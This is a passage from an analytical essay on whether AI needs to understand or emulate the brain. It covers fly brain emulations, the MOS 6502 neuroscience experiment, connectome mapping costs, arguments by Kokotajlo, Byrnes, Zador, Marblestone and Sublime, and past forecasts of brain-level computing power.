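Eon has not shown how much of this behaviour comes from the wiring. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company published the code for its brain model, which is based on the one by Shiu and colleagues, but not the new part that connects the brain to the body. Shiu now works at Eon and co-wrote the brain emulation report. Futurism wrote that the brain model predicted behaviour with 95% accuracy, but that figure matches only the proboscis test and does not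 measure how accurately the simulated fly walks or cleans itself.

The brain map Eon used also doesn't include the nerve cord, where neurons turn the brain's signals into movements of each leg. Other software presumably had to do this instead. The brain model still has no neuromodulators, doesn't learn, and has no activity until something stimulates it.

The release of the male fly map, which does include the nerve cord, led to many more demonstrations. People posted videos of fly brains apparently playing the games Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most did not run a full loop, in which the simulated senses affect the neurons, the neurons move the body and the movement changes what the senses detect next.

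The developer of the Beat Saber fly said that it had learned a single song and couldn't play others, and Mineault concluded that it made little use of what it saw. Other developers trained a flexible program on top of the fly's wiring, or used backpropagation to change the connections. In either case, the performance may come mostly from the training rather than from the fly's original wiring. A flexible enough program could learn to play the game with almost any wiring underneath it.

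Shuffling the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did, would be a good way to check whether the real wiring helps. If a fly with shuffled wiring learns to play just as well, the real wiring contributes nothing. Mineault says getting an intact map to run the whole loop is still a research problem.

### Are simple neurons enough?

The successful fly models are evidence that machines don't need every detail of a biological neuron. Lappalainen and colleagues used units in which the effect of each input fades over time, but which otherwise work like the rectified linear units in an ordinary artificial network. With the right connections, these units predicted the behaviour of real neurons well.

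But the evidence covers only a few circuits, and most link the senses to a simple response. Nobody has shown that the same models can predict how a fly courts a mate, remembers a smell or decides whether to fight. Shiu and colleagues expect their model to do badly where neuromodulators or constant inhibition play a large role. They also doubt that it predicts exact firing rates, even when it correctly predicts which neurons respond.

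Results from flies may not apply to people. Many neurons in the fly's visual system are so small that they can be modeled well as single points. Human pyramidal cells are much larger, and their branches can respond separately. Mineault also notes that wiring is similar from one fly's brain to the next, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning. A map of a mouse's cortex might therefore be harder to interpret than a map of a fly's brain, even if researchers could trace every connection.

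A smaller brain isn't necessarily easier to model. The worm has about 1/550 as many neurons as the fly, but most of them signal with gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, and the worm also relies heavily on chemicals that act outside synapses. A model that ignores these chemicals might work better for a larger brain that depends on them less.

### Could neuroscientists understand a computer chip?

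More data might still not reveal how a brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. The chip has 3,510 transistors and was used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers had photographed it and worked out how every transistor was connected, and their simulation was accurate enough to run old video games.

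Jonas and Kording treated the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviour. They first removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to part of a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped one or two of the games.

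Each transistor in the chip helps with something basic, such as adding two binary digits, so disabling one stops any game that needs that operation from starting. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might see Donkey Kong fail and wrongly conclude that the chip has a special transistor for it.

Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched on more often when the last dot on the screen had a certain brightness, although their job wasn't directly related to brightness. A neuroscientist who saw this pattern in a brain cell might take it as evidence that the cell detects light. A statistical method for finding which parts of a system influence others correctly identified some links, but in one game it missed the effect of the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, on the chip's other stores of data.

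When Jonas and Kording analysed all the transistors together, they found patterns that matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods produced the explanation an engineering student learns, that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is very different from a chip, and that people should be careful about applying their results to brains. They tested the chip on only three games, all of them complicated tasks. If they had made it repeat a single calculation, removing transistors might have revealed much more. A researcher would design new experiments after seeing the first results, but this study mostly applied standard methods to the same three games.

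Their point about wiring has weakened a little since 2017, when they wrote that researchers' methods for getting from anatomy to function did little more than sort cells into types. The model of fly vision does more, but it had a large advantage because scientists already knew that the circuit detects motion. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, went further and used wiring to predict that six types of fly neuron help detect shapes, though experiments have yet to test this. For most of the human cortex, nobody can describe the task precisely enough to train a model in the same way.

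The chip also shows that people can copy a system without understanding it. The simulation of the chip worked because engineers knew how the transistors connected and exactly what each one did. Neuroscientists increasingly know how neurons connect, but they still lack an equally exact description of what each neuron does.

### From a fly to a human brain

The human brain has roughly 500,000 times as many neurons as the male fly. Berg and colleagues estimate that correcting the male fly map took 44 person-years, or about 3,800 neurons per person-year. According to Mineault, the earlier female map took 33 person-years for about 127,000 neurons, which is almost the same rate.

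The table shows what it would take to map larger brains at the rate researchers mapped the male fly. The imaging figures assume that time grows in proportion to tissue volume. The costs assume $100 per neuron, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for recent maps of young zebrafish.

| | Male fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 166,700 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Correcting the map (person-years) | 44 | 18,000 | 23 million |
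| Imaging (years of work for one microscope) | 8 | 46,000 | 130 million |
| Cost at $100 per neuron | $17 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |

Ten thousand people working full time would need just under two years to correct the map of a mouse brain, and about 2,300 years for a human brain. Mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated than a fly's, so each one would probably take longer to correct.

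But these rates will probably change. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, 165 times as much as the recent zebrafish maps. If the cost per neuron fell by another factor of 165, mapping a human brain would cost about $52 billion. The newest software makes at most a tenth as many of the most important errors as earlier methods, which greatly reduces the work left for people. Light microscopes can already image a whole, chemically expanded mouse brain far faster than electron microscopes can, but not yet in enough detail to trace every connection.

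Maps of mammal brains so far cover only small pieces. The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue, which the MICrONS project published in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, or about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but researchers have corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre and contains about 16,000 neurons, of which researchers have fully corrected 104.

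Eon says it plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Wissner-Gross argues that going from a fly to a mouse is a question of "scale, not of kind". But no complete map of a mouse brain exists, and current projects aim to map only 2% to 3% of one. His argument also assumes that the simple model neurons that worked for the fly will work for a mouse, which the fly emulation doesn't show.

Recording a brain's activity may be harder than mapping it. Researchers can preserve dead tissue and image it for as long as they need, but they have to record from a living brain without damaging it. In a mouse, the best methods can follow about a million neurons at once, or roughly 1% of its brain, but are often too slow to catch every spike. In young zebrafish, which are transparent, researchers have recorded from about 80% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone had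 recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons at once.

They propose getting around this by studying small animals first. Researchers would measure the wiring, molecules and activity of the same worm, fish or fly, then learn to predict the activity from the wiring and molecules. If the method worked, they could apply it to a mammal whose activity they can't fully record. An accurate model would also help settle the question both sides of the argument leave open, because researchers could remove one biological detail at a time and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

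Progress may have been slow partly because few people work on the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. More people and money could speed up the mapping considerably, but would not remove the physical limits on recording from a living mammal's brain.

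## Must the brain be understood before machines can match it?

Engineers probably don't have to understand the brain to build machines that match it. No major advance in AI has depended on fully explaining how brains work, and today's language models use little from neuroscience beyond the artificial neuron. It is harder to say whether discovering part of how the brain works, such as how it learns from so little experience, would make progress much faster. Researchers who disagree about this mostly accept the same biology but draw different conclusions from it.

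### Would the brain look different if AI were easy?

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) dismisses as bogus the common kind of argument that machines must be a long way from matching the brain because it is complex, mysterious and efficient and took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce. In his view, the brain would look just as it does even if a simple network ten times its size could do the same work. He was writing about transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

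Several pressures favour a complicated brain over a large, simple one in animals, but few of them apply to an engineer with a large data centre. A brain ten times as big would use ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth even harder. An animal also can't spend ten times as long learning, because a predator might kill it first, so it does better with some instincts. Complicated designs are little harder for evolution to find, since selection acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway. An animal without instincts might be very capable but have no interest in reproducing. Much of the brain's complexity may therefore control what an animal wants rather than how well it thinks.

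This is an argument about how strongly the brain's complexity should change anyone's mind. By Bayes' rule, learning that the brain is complex multiplies the odds that AI is hard by

P(complex brain if AI is hard) ÷ P(complex brain if AI is easy)

Suppose someone initially thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If they would expect a complex brain with 99% probability in the hard case and 95% in the easy case, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.04, and their estimate that AI is hard rises from 50% to only 51%. If they would expect a complex brain only half the time in the easy case, their estimate rises to 66%. Kokotajlo's reasons all support a high probability in the easy case, and they are convincing for complexity in general. But they don't show that AI is easy, because a ratio near 1 gives almost no support to either side.

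An argument from biology can still work, but Kokotajlo says it must also show that the feature is necessary for the AI in question and that engineers are unlikely to find it soon after their machines are big enough and have trained for long enough.

He sketches such an argument for sample efficiency. Call centres and truck driving produce plenty of data, but a transformative AI would have to do tasks with less data, such as running companies, leading armies and designing new chips. If it learned slowly, it would make damaging mistakes, and the world would change before it had finished learning. Researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn from as little data as people do. Larger networks need less data, but size alone may not close the gap, and searching for better methods by trial and error could take as long as evolution did.

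Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but did not accept it, partly because he had not checked its claims. He suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aeroplanes would need a bird's energy efficiency and its control in the air. Aeroplanes turned out not to need the efficiency, and control was easier to achieve than expected.

The gap in sample efficiency is real, so this argument is much stronger than a list of missing biological parts. Because many copies of a model can pool what they learn, the argument's weakest point is its claim that machines need to learn as efficiently as people.

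### Birds and aeroplanes

In Kokotajlo's comparison with flight, an imaginary sceptic in the late 1800s points out that birds flap their wings while flying machines have propellers. The sceptic adds that birds may sense tiny eddies between their feathers, that they can grow new feathers and flesh, and that nobody understands how they soar for miles without flapping. These points were all true or at least reasonable, but people built working aeroplanes anyway.

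A better forecaster of powered flight would have tracked engines' power-to-weight ratio. Kokotajlo guessed this before he had any data, then hired an assistant to collect figures for historical engines. Powered aeroplanes first flew at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. He concludes that the Wright brothers' insights and experiments helped determine who would fly first, but not in which decade.

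The corresponding milestone for AI would be a network the size of a human brain, trained for a human lifetime. An optimist in Kokotajlo's dialogue expects human-level AI within a few years of that milestone. Kokotajlo himself treats flight as only weak evidence for this prediction.

Nobody can say for certain whether machines have reached the milestone, because that depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power is right. An engineer in 1900 could measure an engine's weight and power and compare them with a bird's, but nobody can yet measure a brain's computing power in the same way.

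Another objection came from a reader of the post, who suggested that nuclear fusion supports the opposite conclusion. Physicists know how stars produce energy, and they know that a reactor has to reach a certain temperature and pressure and control the plasma, but decades of work haven't produced a commercial power station. The conclusion therefore depends on which technology we pick for the comparison. Kokotajlo himself had asked for a wider study of attempts to build something that already existed in nature.

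Another reader pointed out that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once. This could mean that intelligence is harder to produce. It could also mean that a large brain rarely helps an animal enough to make up for the food it needs, in which case we could infer little from its rarity about how hard it is to build one.

A more serious objection is that flight had a known physical theory and a clear measure of success, while intelligence has neither. The claim about flight's theory is only partly true. Physicists knew the basic laws of motion, but the Wright brothers had no reliable theory of wings. They studied birds, flew kites, built a wind tunnel and collected their own measurements.

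The part about measurement is harder to answer. A wing has to produce enough lift to support a given weight, and an engineer can test it in a wind tunnel without building the rest of the aeroplane. Nobody has found a comparable single quantity for intelligence. A language model's loss falls fairly predictably with more training, but nobody has a theory of what loss corresponds to human ability.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, prefers to compare human-level AI with travel to the Moon. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have argued convincingly about whether chemical rockets would get there, because nobody knew how the energy of chemical reactions compared with the pull of Earth's gravity. Similarly, Brooks says, nobody can estimate how difficult human-level AI will be without knowing what technology it will use. He then concludes that it will be out of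 reach "for a long, long time", but he can't know that if nobody can estimate the difficulty.

Kokotajlo also made a mistake that gives the sceptics some support. To show how easy flight becomes with very powerful engines, he described a craft with rotors above a low, heavy body and assumed that the weight would keep it level, as in a pendulum. It wouldn't, because the rotors tilt with the body and push it further sideways. In a later review of *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, he wrote that he still endorsed the argument, but that the embarrassment had made him take somewhat more seriously the idea that AI researchers are missing important insights.

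### A simple method in a complicated organ

Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety, thinks engineers may discover the brain's method of learning long before anyone can explain the cells that carry it out.

One of his examples is a small group of neurons that controls stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. The neurons produce a steady rhythm in a way so complicated that researchers still struggle to explain it. But the task itself is simple enough that a programmer can do it in a single line of code.

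Byrnes expects much of the brain to be like this. A brain process is useful only if it exploits some regularity in the world, so people should be able to work out what it does and write a program that does the same. On this view, removing glial cells from a brain would break many of its computations, because evolution uses whatever is available. But a brain that had evolved without glial cells would probably do the same things another way.

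He is most confident about the neocortex, which he sees as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, predicts what will happen and chooses actions that bring rewards. He is much less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem, which control many instincts. An instinct may have no neat explanation if, for example, it helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situations and harmed them in 499 others.

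Byrnes therefore claims that human intelligence may be easier to understand than the nervous system of a tiny worm, though not because the human brain is simpler. Human intelligence is a known set of abilities, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool, so researchers know what they are trying to explain. To understand everything a worm's neurons do, researchers would have to work out whether each chemical quirk helps the worm in some rare situation or is only a side effect.

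Artificial networks show that a learning method can be much simpler than what it produces. The program that trains a language model is short compared with the hundreds of billions of parameters it adjusts, and engineers can write it without knowing what most of those parameters will do.

The brain's method also has to fit in the human genome, which limits its length. But even a program of a few megabytes can be extremely hard to guess, so the genome's size doesn't show that anyone will find the method soon.

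Byrnes is right that complicated cells may carry out a simple method, but the crab example makes such a method look easier to find than it is. Anyone can observe a rhythm and copy it, but "learns to predict things" is too vague to turn into a program that learns as people do. Jonas and Kording's experiment is also discouraging, because standard neuroscience methods failed to reveal the simple principle on which the chip they studied works. Byrnes believes that researchers already vaguely understand the neocortex's method, but he calls this a gut feeling without much justification. He accepts that many neuroscientists know far more than he does and expect the study of the brain to take centuries.

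In 2025 Byrnes argued that discovering such a method could lead to rapid progress. That is plausible if today's hardware is already sufficient, because the method would then avoid the decades-long wait for faster computers that backpropagation faced. It would still take time to refine, and a robot would have to practise in real time. Even if Byrnes is right, the discovery could be a long way off, and so could AGI.

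### Starting with animals

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) call for AI researchers to learn much more from the brain. They argue that neuroscience has long driven progress in AI, and that faster progress requires investment in basic research that combines the two fields. The 27 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning.

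They think AI has concentrated too much on games and language, which are especially well developed in people or unique to us. All animals share older abilities, such as perceiving their surroundings and moving through them, that evolution has refined for more than 500 million years. Much of this ability depends on an animal's body and on circuits that its genes lay out before it learns anything.

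Zador and colleagues therefore propose an "embodied Turing test". In the usual Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the embodied version, an artificial animal must handle the physical world as skilfully as the living one. A judge might compare how a robot mouse and a real mouse explore an unfamiliar room, squeeze through a gap and escape from a threat. They say that building models that can pass such tests would provide a roadmap for the next generation of AI.

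The test would measure something that text benchmarks miss, and its results would matter to anyone who wants a robot to work outdoors. But a roadmap needs evidence that one stage depends on another, and language models learned to write without first learning to move.

Anthony Zador acknowledged this problem in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (2024), telling Paul Middlebrooks that transformers are "almost a counterexample to the successes of NeuroAI". They look very little like anything he expects to find in a brain, and he attributes their success mainly to how well they run on graphics chips.

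He also admitted he had been wrong about language. Until the week he first used ChatGPT, he believed that no language model could be any good without "grounding", meaning some direct experience of the things words refer to. He had argued about it with people at Google and DeepMind who were already using models that worked.

For a while, Zador could still stump ChatGPT by asking what is wrong with making shoelaces from uncooked spaghetti, a question that requires some knowledge of physical objects. GPT-4 answered it with a long explanation. Zador now thinks language is in some sense a closed system, like whole numbers under addition. Adding two whole numbers always gives another whole number, and similarly, a model trained only on words can apparently answer almost any question in words.

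Zador still expects biology to help with other problems. He told Middlebrooks that animals grow up through something like a developmental curriculum, which might show engineers how to train machines with less data. He also wants to know how an animal balances many goals at once, and whether spikes could save energy. These are reasonable research suggestions, but none of them shows that engineers need the answers to build machines that match people.

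The embodied Turing test doesn't require any neuroscience either, since a robot mouse could pass with a design nothing like a mouse's brain. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University suggests that models in this field should also have internal activity similar to a brain's, according to Brain Inspired's *BI 209 Aran Nayebi*. Adding that requirement would make the test a better measure of whether a model explains the brain but a worse measure of AI, because a machine could do everything a mouse does and still fail.

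### The brain's reward functions

Adam Marblestone, who worked on neuroscience at DeepMind and co-wrote the paper with Zador, thinks researchers trying to explain the brain's advantage have focused too much on its architecture and learning rule. In December 2025 he told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that the field has neglected what the brain trains itself to do.

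A language model is trained mostly on one simple goal, predicting the next token. Marblestone suspects that evolution gave the brain many specific goals, for different areas and different stages of development, so that a child learns useful things in a useful order. He calls this a personal hunch.

Genes can't refer to things that didn't exist when they evolved, yet people feel embarrassed when they say something foolish on a podcast. Marblestone explains how this might work using a theory by Byrnes that divides the brain into two parts. A "Steering Subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and rewards. A "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, builds a model of the world.

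He uses the fear of spiders as an example:

1. The Steering Subsystem has its own crude vision. When something small and dark moves quickly towards the body, it triggers a flinch.
2. Some neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, learn to predict the flinch from whatever was happening just before it.
3. These neurons receive signals from the cortex, which has concepts such as "spider" as well as raw images.
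4. The word "spider" therefore becomes a predictor of the flinch, and someone who hears that there is a spider on their back reacts before seeing it.

In this way, a few innate reactions can produce fears and desires about things our ancestors never encountered. The instructions could also be short. A reward function may take only one line of code, so a thousand of them would fit easily into the genome.

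Researchers who catalogued the cells of the mouse brain found many more unusual cell types in regions associated with steering than in the cortex. This is some evidence that genes wire the steering circuits individually while the cortex repeats one general design, but it doesn't show that the steering circuits are why people learn so efficiently. A more direct test would be to train two identical networks on the same data, one with a single goal and the other with a sequence of brain-inspired goals, and see which needed less of it.

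Language models also show that a machine doesn't need all of these rewards. A baby may need an interest in faces and voices to learn to talk, but Marblestone accepts that language models have learned language without that interest. He makes no strong claim that language models can't lead to AGI, but they seem "weirdly different" from the brain to him, and he would be more confident if the methods that worked best looked more like the brain.

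Marblestone wants a concentrated effort to find out how the brain works, costing between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars. E11 Bio, a project he supports, aims to reduce the cost of a complete mouse connectome from billions of dollars to tens of millions. A human brain is about 1,000 times as big, so even at $20 million per mouse, a human connectome would cost $20 billion. Marblestone would map a whole mouse brain, the brains of several other mammals with different social instincts, and only the steering regions of a human brain.

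Patel asked why a map of the brain's wiring, or connectome, would help when engineers can inspect every weight in a language model and still can't fully explain why it is intelligent. Marblestone replied that engineers do understand such models in another sense, because they know the architecture, learning rule, starting weights, training data and goal. He wants the same kind of description for the brain, and thinks a connectome would rule out many possibilities. For example, it could show whether the front of the brain connects to hearing areas in the same way as to visual areas. This work is more likely to succeed than an attempt to explain every circuit, because its aim is far more modest. He accepts that it would have little practical effect if AGI arrived within a few years.

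Another reason to study the steering regions is Byrnes's worry, as Marblestone reports it, that a machine may need far fewer innate rewards to be highly capable than to have anything like human ethics and social instincts. If so, engineers could match the brain's abilities without understanding it, but they would not know how to make the machine care about people.

### Are deep networks a dead end?

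In *The AI Race* (2024), Jérémie Sublime doubts that more computing power or data will turn today's networks into AGI, whatever neuroscientists discover. He sets a high bar for AGI, defining it as a system that could do any intellectual task a person can, but faster and better. His objections concern how engineers build and train artificial networks, and do not depend on how much simpler their units are than biological neurons.

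His first objection is that a network has fixed inputs and outputs, and that engineers who change these or any other part of the architecture must retrain it from scratch. Later work contradicts this. Pan and colleagues, for example, turned an ordinary language model into a spiking one without repeating its original training, and it kept nearly all of its performance.

Fixed outputs also restrict a model less than it might seem. People have fixed inputs and outputs too, and they still learn to use new tools. A language model can only produce tokens, but tokens can spell out a computer program, a chess move or a command to another machine. If people let a model run commands on a networked computer, it can contact other computers without any change to its output layer. Fixed interfaces therefore don't make it "absolutely impossible" for an AI to connect to systems it wasn't meant to, as Sublime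 says they do.

Sublime also argues that gradient-based training limits the tasks a network can learn, because the objective must be differentiable, meaning that the score must change smoothly as the output changes. Many goals aren't differentiable. For example, a program either passes a test or fails it, and a Go player either wins or loses.

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem. It never differentiates the score, only the probability that the model assigns to its own actions:

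change in weight = step size × reward × slope of ln p

Here p is the probability of the action the model took. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, w, and writes a working program with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), currently 60%. The slope of ln p with respect to w is 1 − p, or 0.4. If the program passes its test, the reward is 1, and a step size of 0.5 raises w by 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2. This increases the probability of writing the working program to about 65% without anyone having to differentiate the test. Companies now train language models on programming and mathematics this way, and Sublime's own paper describes how AlphaGo used reinforcement learning to master Go.

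Sublime makes a more general argument that repeated training can't produce an explosion of intelligence. He defines a quantity L that measures how far a trained network can go beyond its examples. If L is zero, the network can handle only what it has already seen. He states that L approaches zero as the number of examples grows without limit, and concludes that each round of training will bring less improvement until progress stops.

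Sublime's conclusion doesn't follow, even if L behaves as he says. Steps can shrink towards zero while their total grows without limit, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. And if progress does stop, it may stop well above human level. Neither people nor earlier programs could compete with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero after it had trained against itself for about 40 days. Sublime's argument also assumes a fixed architecture, but researchers keep changing theirs, and people who fear an intelligence explosion expect AI to help make those changes.

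Sublime's examples of poor reasoning by AI quickly became outdated. He calls the reasoning of language models an illusion produced mainly by enormous amounts of data, and lists mistakes such as inventing scientific papers. He also takes his article's separate discussions of games, art and conversation as proof that AI isn't general. A single model can now hold conversations, interpret pictures and write programs. This doesn't settle whether such models reason as we do. Zador says that a model given an altered version of a well-known logic puzzle may still reflexively give the original solution.

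Sublime's stronger criticisms are that networks need a lot of data and are hard to update. These weaknesses limit how well current methods work, but they don't prove that networks are the wrong basis for AGI. Sublime himself expects deep learning to remain the main approach to AI for decades.

### What AI took from neuroscience

Past progress in AI does not seem to have required a thorough understanding of the brain. Some advances followed discoveries in neuroscience, but the ideas that engineers borrowed were usually simple.

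| Advance | What it owed to research on brains and behaviour |
|---|---|
| The artificial neuron | A much simplified account of how a neuron fires |
| Convolution | The discovery of cells in the visual cortex that respond to features in small parts of a scene |
| Temporal-difference learning | Experiments on how animals learn to expect rewards |
| Backpropagation, in its 1986 form | Nothing directly |
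| The transformer | Very little beyond its units |
| Scaling (larger networks and more training) | Nothing directly, though brains showed that large networks could be intelligent |

In a 2017 review, Demis Hassabis and colleagues at DeepMind credited both convolution and reinforcement learning to neuroscience and psychology. For convolution, engineers took one fact about the visual cortex and adapted it for computers by making units in different places share the same weights.

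Temporal-difference learning is a kind of reinforcement learning that doesn't have to wait for the final result. It learns from changes in its own predictions:

prediction error = reward + value of the new situation − value of the old one

For example, a program estimates that it has a 50% chance of winning a game. After the next move, it raises the estimate to 70%. There is no reward yet, so the error is 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the program increases its estimate for the earlier position. (The full version usually gives later rewards slightly less weight.)

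Neuroscientists later found that dopamine seems to signal an error of this kind. Marblestone says that the computer scientist Richard Sutton developed the method separately. Patel sees a wider pattern in which engineers find something that works and neuroscientists then discover something similar in the brain. For instance, convolutional networks became some of the best models of the visual system. In such cases AI helped explain the brain, whereas we would expect the reverse if machines had to wait for neuroscience.

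Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* makes the best-known general case against building human knowledge into AI. He argued that researchers repeatedly try to copy how they think people solve a problem. In his account, this helps at first, but general methods that make use of more computing power eventually do much better.

According to Sublime, the Go program AlphaGo first learned from 30 million moves in 160,000 human games. AlphaGo Zero, which became the stronger player, used no human games. It played about 200 million games against itself, which Sublime estimates would take a person 45,000 years.

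StarCraft, however, has so many possible situations that DeepMind's AlphaStar couldn't learn the game entirely from scratch. It first learned from 65,000 human games, then practised against itself. A general method may therefore need some help when there are too many possibilities to explore.

The bitter lesson is a problem for anyone who wants to build an animal's innate knowledge into a machine by hand, but much less of one for Byrnes, who is looking for a general learning method that would also improve with more computation. Sutton's own method has roots in the study of animals, so his lesson can't mean that engineers have nothing to learn from nature.

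It also works best where experience is easy to gather. A program can play 200 million games of Go in a few weeks, but a robot can't make that many attempts at caring for elderly patients. Ideas from the brain are most likely to help with tasks like this, where a machine has to learn from a few real attempts and mistakes can do serious harm.

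## How quickly could the gap close?

Machines could match people on most cognitive tasks in the early 2030s if AI keeps improving at its recent rate. If progress slows or present methods fall short, it could take decades longer. Forecasters have much less evidence for predicting when machines will learn as efficiently as people or move around as well as animals. A faithful copy of a human brain is probably furthest away, but a machine doesn't have to copy the brain to do what people do.

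People often treat these as a single gap, and then take progress in one area as evidence about another. There are really three:

- performance on cognitive tasks, such as writing a program or planning an experiment, whatever method the machine uses
- brain-like learning and physical skill, including learning from little experience and coping with unfamiliar places
- biological fidelity, or how closely a machine copies what happens inside a brain

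Several of the best-known forecasts cover only computing power. Machines need a lot of it, but a faster computer doesn't close any of these gaps by itself.

### Earlier forecasts

Moravec's 1998 paper gave a date for affordable hardware as powerful as a brain, and he forecast the robots themselves in *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008). The inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated his own dates in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In 2011, Kaku discussed the future of robots in *Is this sci fi* (The Christian Science Monitor). Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report is the most detailed forecast of this kind. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, summarised it for general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*.

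| Forecast | Claim | What it concerns | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | A brain's computing power in home computers before 2030 | Computing power | Not due yet; close on speed, far behind on memory |
| Kurzweil's chart | An insect brain's computing power for $1,000 by about 2001 | Computing power | Roughly right on Moravec's scale |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A human brain's computing power for $1,000 around 2023 | Computing power | Missed |
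| Moravec, 2008 | Lizard-like robots that do simple chores by 2010 | Physical skill | Missed |
| Moravec, 2008 | A freely moving robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040 | Cognitive tasks and physical skill | Not due yet |
| Kaku, 2011 | Robots as smart as a cat, dog or monkey "eventually" | Mainly physical skill | Too vague to check |
| Cotra, 2020 | A 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2055 | Cognitive tasks | Not due yet; progress has been faster than she assumed |

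Moravec expected computers suitable for humanlike robots to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He estimated they would need to run at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. In 2020 an Nvidia V100 reached about that speed for $10,000, if one arithmetic operation counts as one instruction. The price of that speed would fall to $1,000 by 2030 if it halved about every three years, or by around 2027 if it halved every two years.

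He did much worse on memory. He thought a computer needs about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and that this ratio had stayed constant throughout the history of computing. A brain seemed to fit the pattern, since 100 trillion synapses at one byte each make 100 million megabytes. An H100 chip holds about 80,000 megabytes, so storing that much would take 1,250 chips. The chip has less than a ten-thousandth of the memory that Moravec's ratio requires for its speed.

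Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 100 times Moravec's figure. At the V100's price, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ calculations a second in 2020, so the price of computation would have had to fall a thousandfold by 2023 to meet Kurzweil's date. If the price halves every two years, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2040, about 13 years after it buys Moravec's figure.

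Piekniewski's blog post *Singularity missed* (2024) argues that Kurzweil's forecasts were already at least 23 years late, because $1,000 did not yet buy the insect-brain capability he had predicted. That implies a predicted date of about 2001, and by Moravec's figures personal computers did reach the insect range around then. The post is more convincing when it questions whether brains belong on a chart of computing speed at all, since labels like "insect brain" encourage readers to expect insect-like behaviour.

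In 2008, Moravec forecast that by 2010 robots as big as people would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. He thought this would take 20,000 MIPS, and ordinary desktop computers already had more than 10,000. Computing power reached the required level roughly on time, but the robots he predicted had not arrived by 2010.

Moravec expected robots to acquire each animal's skills soon after they had enough computing power. If computing power wasn't the main obstacle, he wrote, people would "find specific animal or human skills that elude implementation in robots" even with enough of it. He put a mouse at 100,000 MIPS, a thousandth of a V100's computing power, yet in 2022 Zador and colleagues were still proposing a convincing robot mouse as a future challenge. Either Moravec's figure for the mouse is much too low, or something else is holding robots back, such as poor sensors,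 too little practice or the wrong learning method.

Kaku's forecast shows why it is worth checking original sources. The *Michio Kaku* page on Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website, lists his prediction that robots would be as intelligent as a mouse by 2020 and a dog by 2030 as a failure. It cites his 2011 book without a page number. In his 2011 interview, Kaku gave no such dates, and he mentioned 2100 when discussing the dangers of smarter robots.

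### How Cotra calculated a date

Cotra wanted to know when a company could afford to train a network to do the hardest mental tasks that people do. Her method, known as biological anchors, has four steps:

1. Estimate the brain's computing power. Cotra drew on Carlsmith's work, which gives about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She then assumed that the network would have to be about ten times as big as a brain, in case its design was less efficient.
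2. Estimate the computation needed for training. A network learns a task by trying it many times, so the total is the network's FLOP/s, multiplied by the seconds that each try takes and the number of tries.
3. Work out the cost, and project how quickly it will fall as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve.
4. Project how much companies will be able to spend, and find the year when they can afford the training.

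Cotra repeated the calculation with several other guesses about the computation required, including the total that animals' brains performed over all of evolution. She then combined the results, giving more weight to the guesses she found more plausible.

According to Karnofsky, reviewers most disputed the length of each try. A company can give a network a million tries at labelling a picture, but a million tries at a month-long research project would take far more computation. However, the network may not need to practise the whole project. If it learns to add a good next sentence to an unfinished essay, it can write a whole essay by repeating that step.

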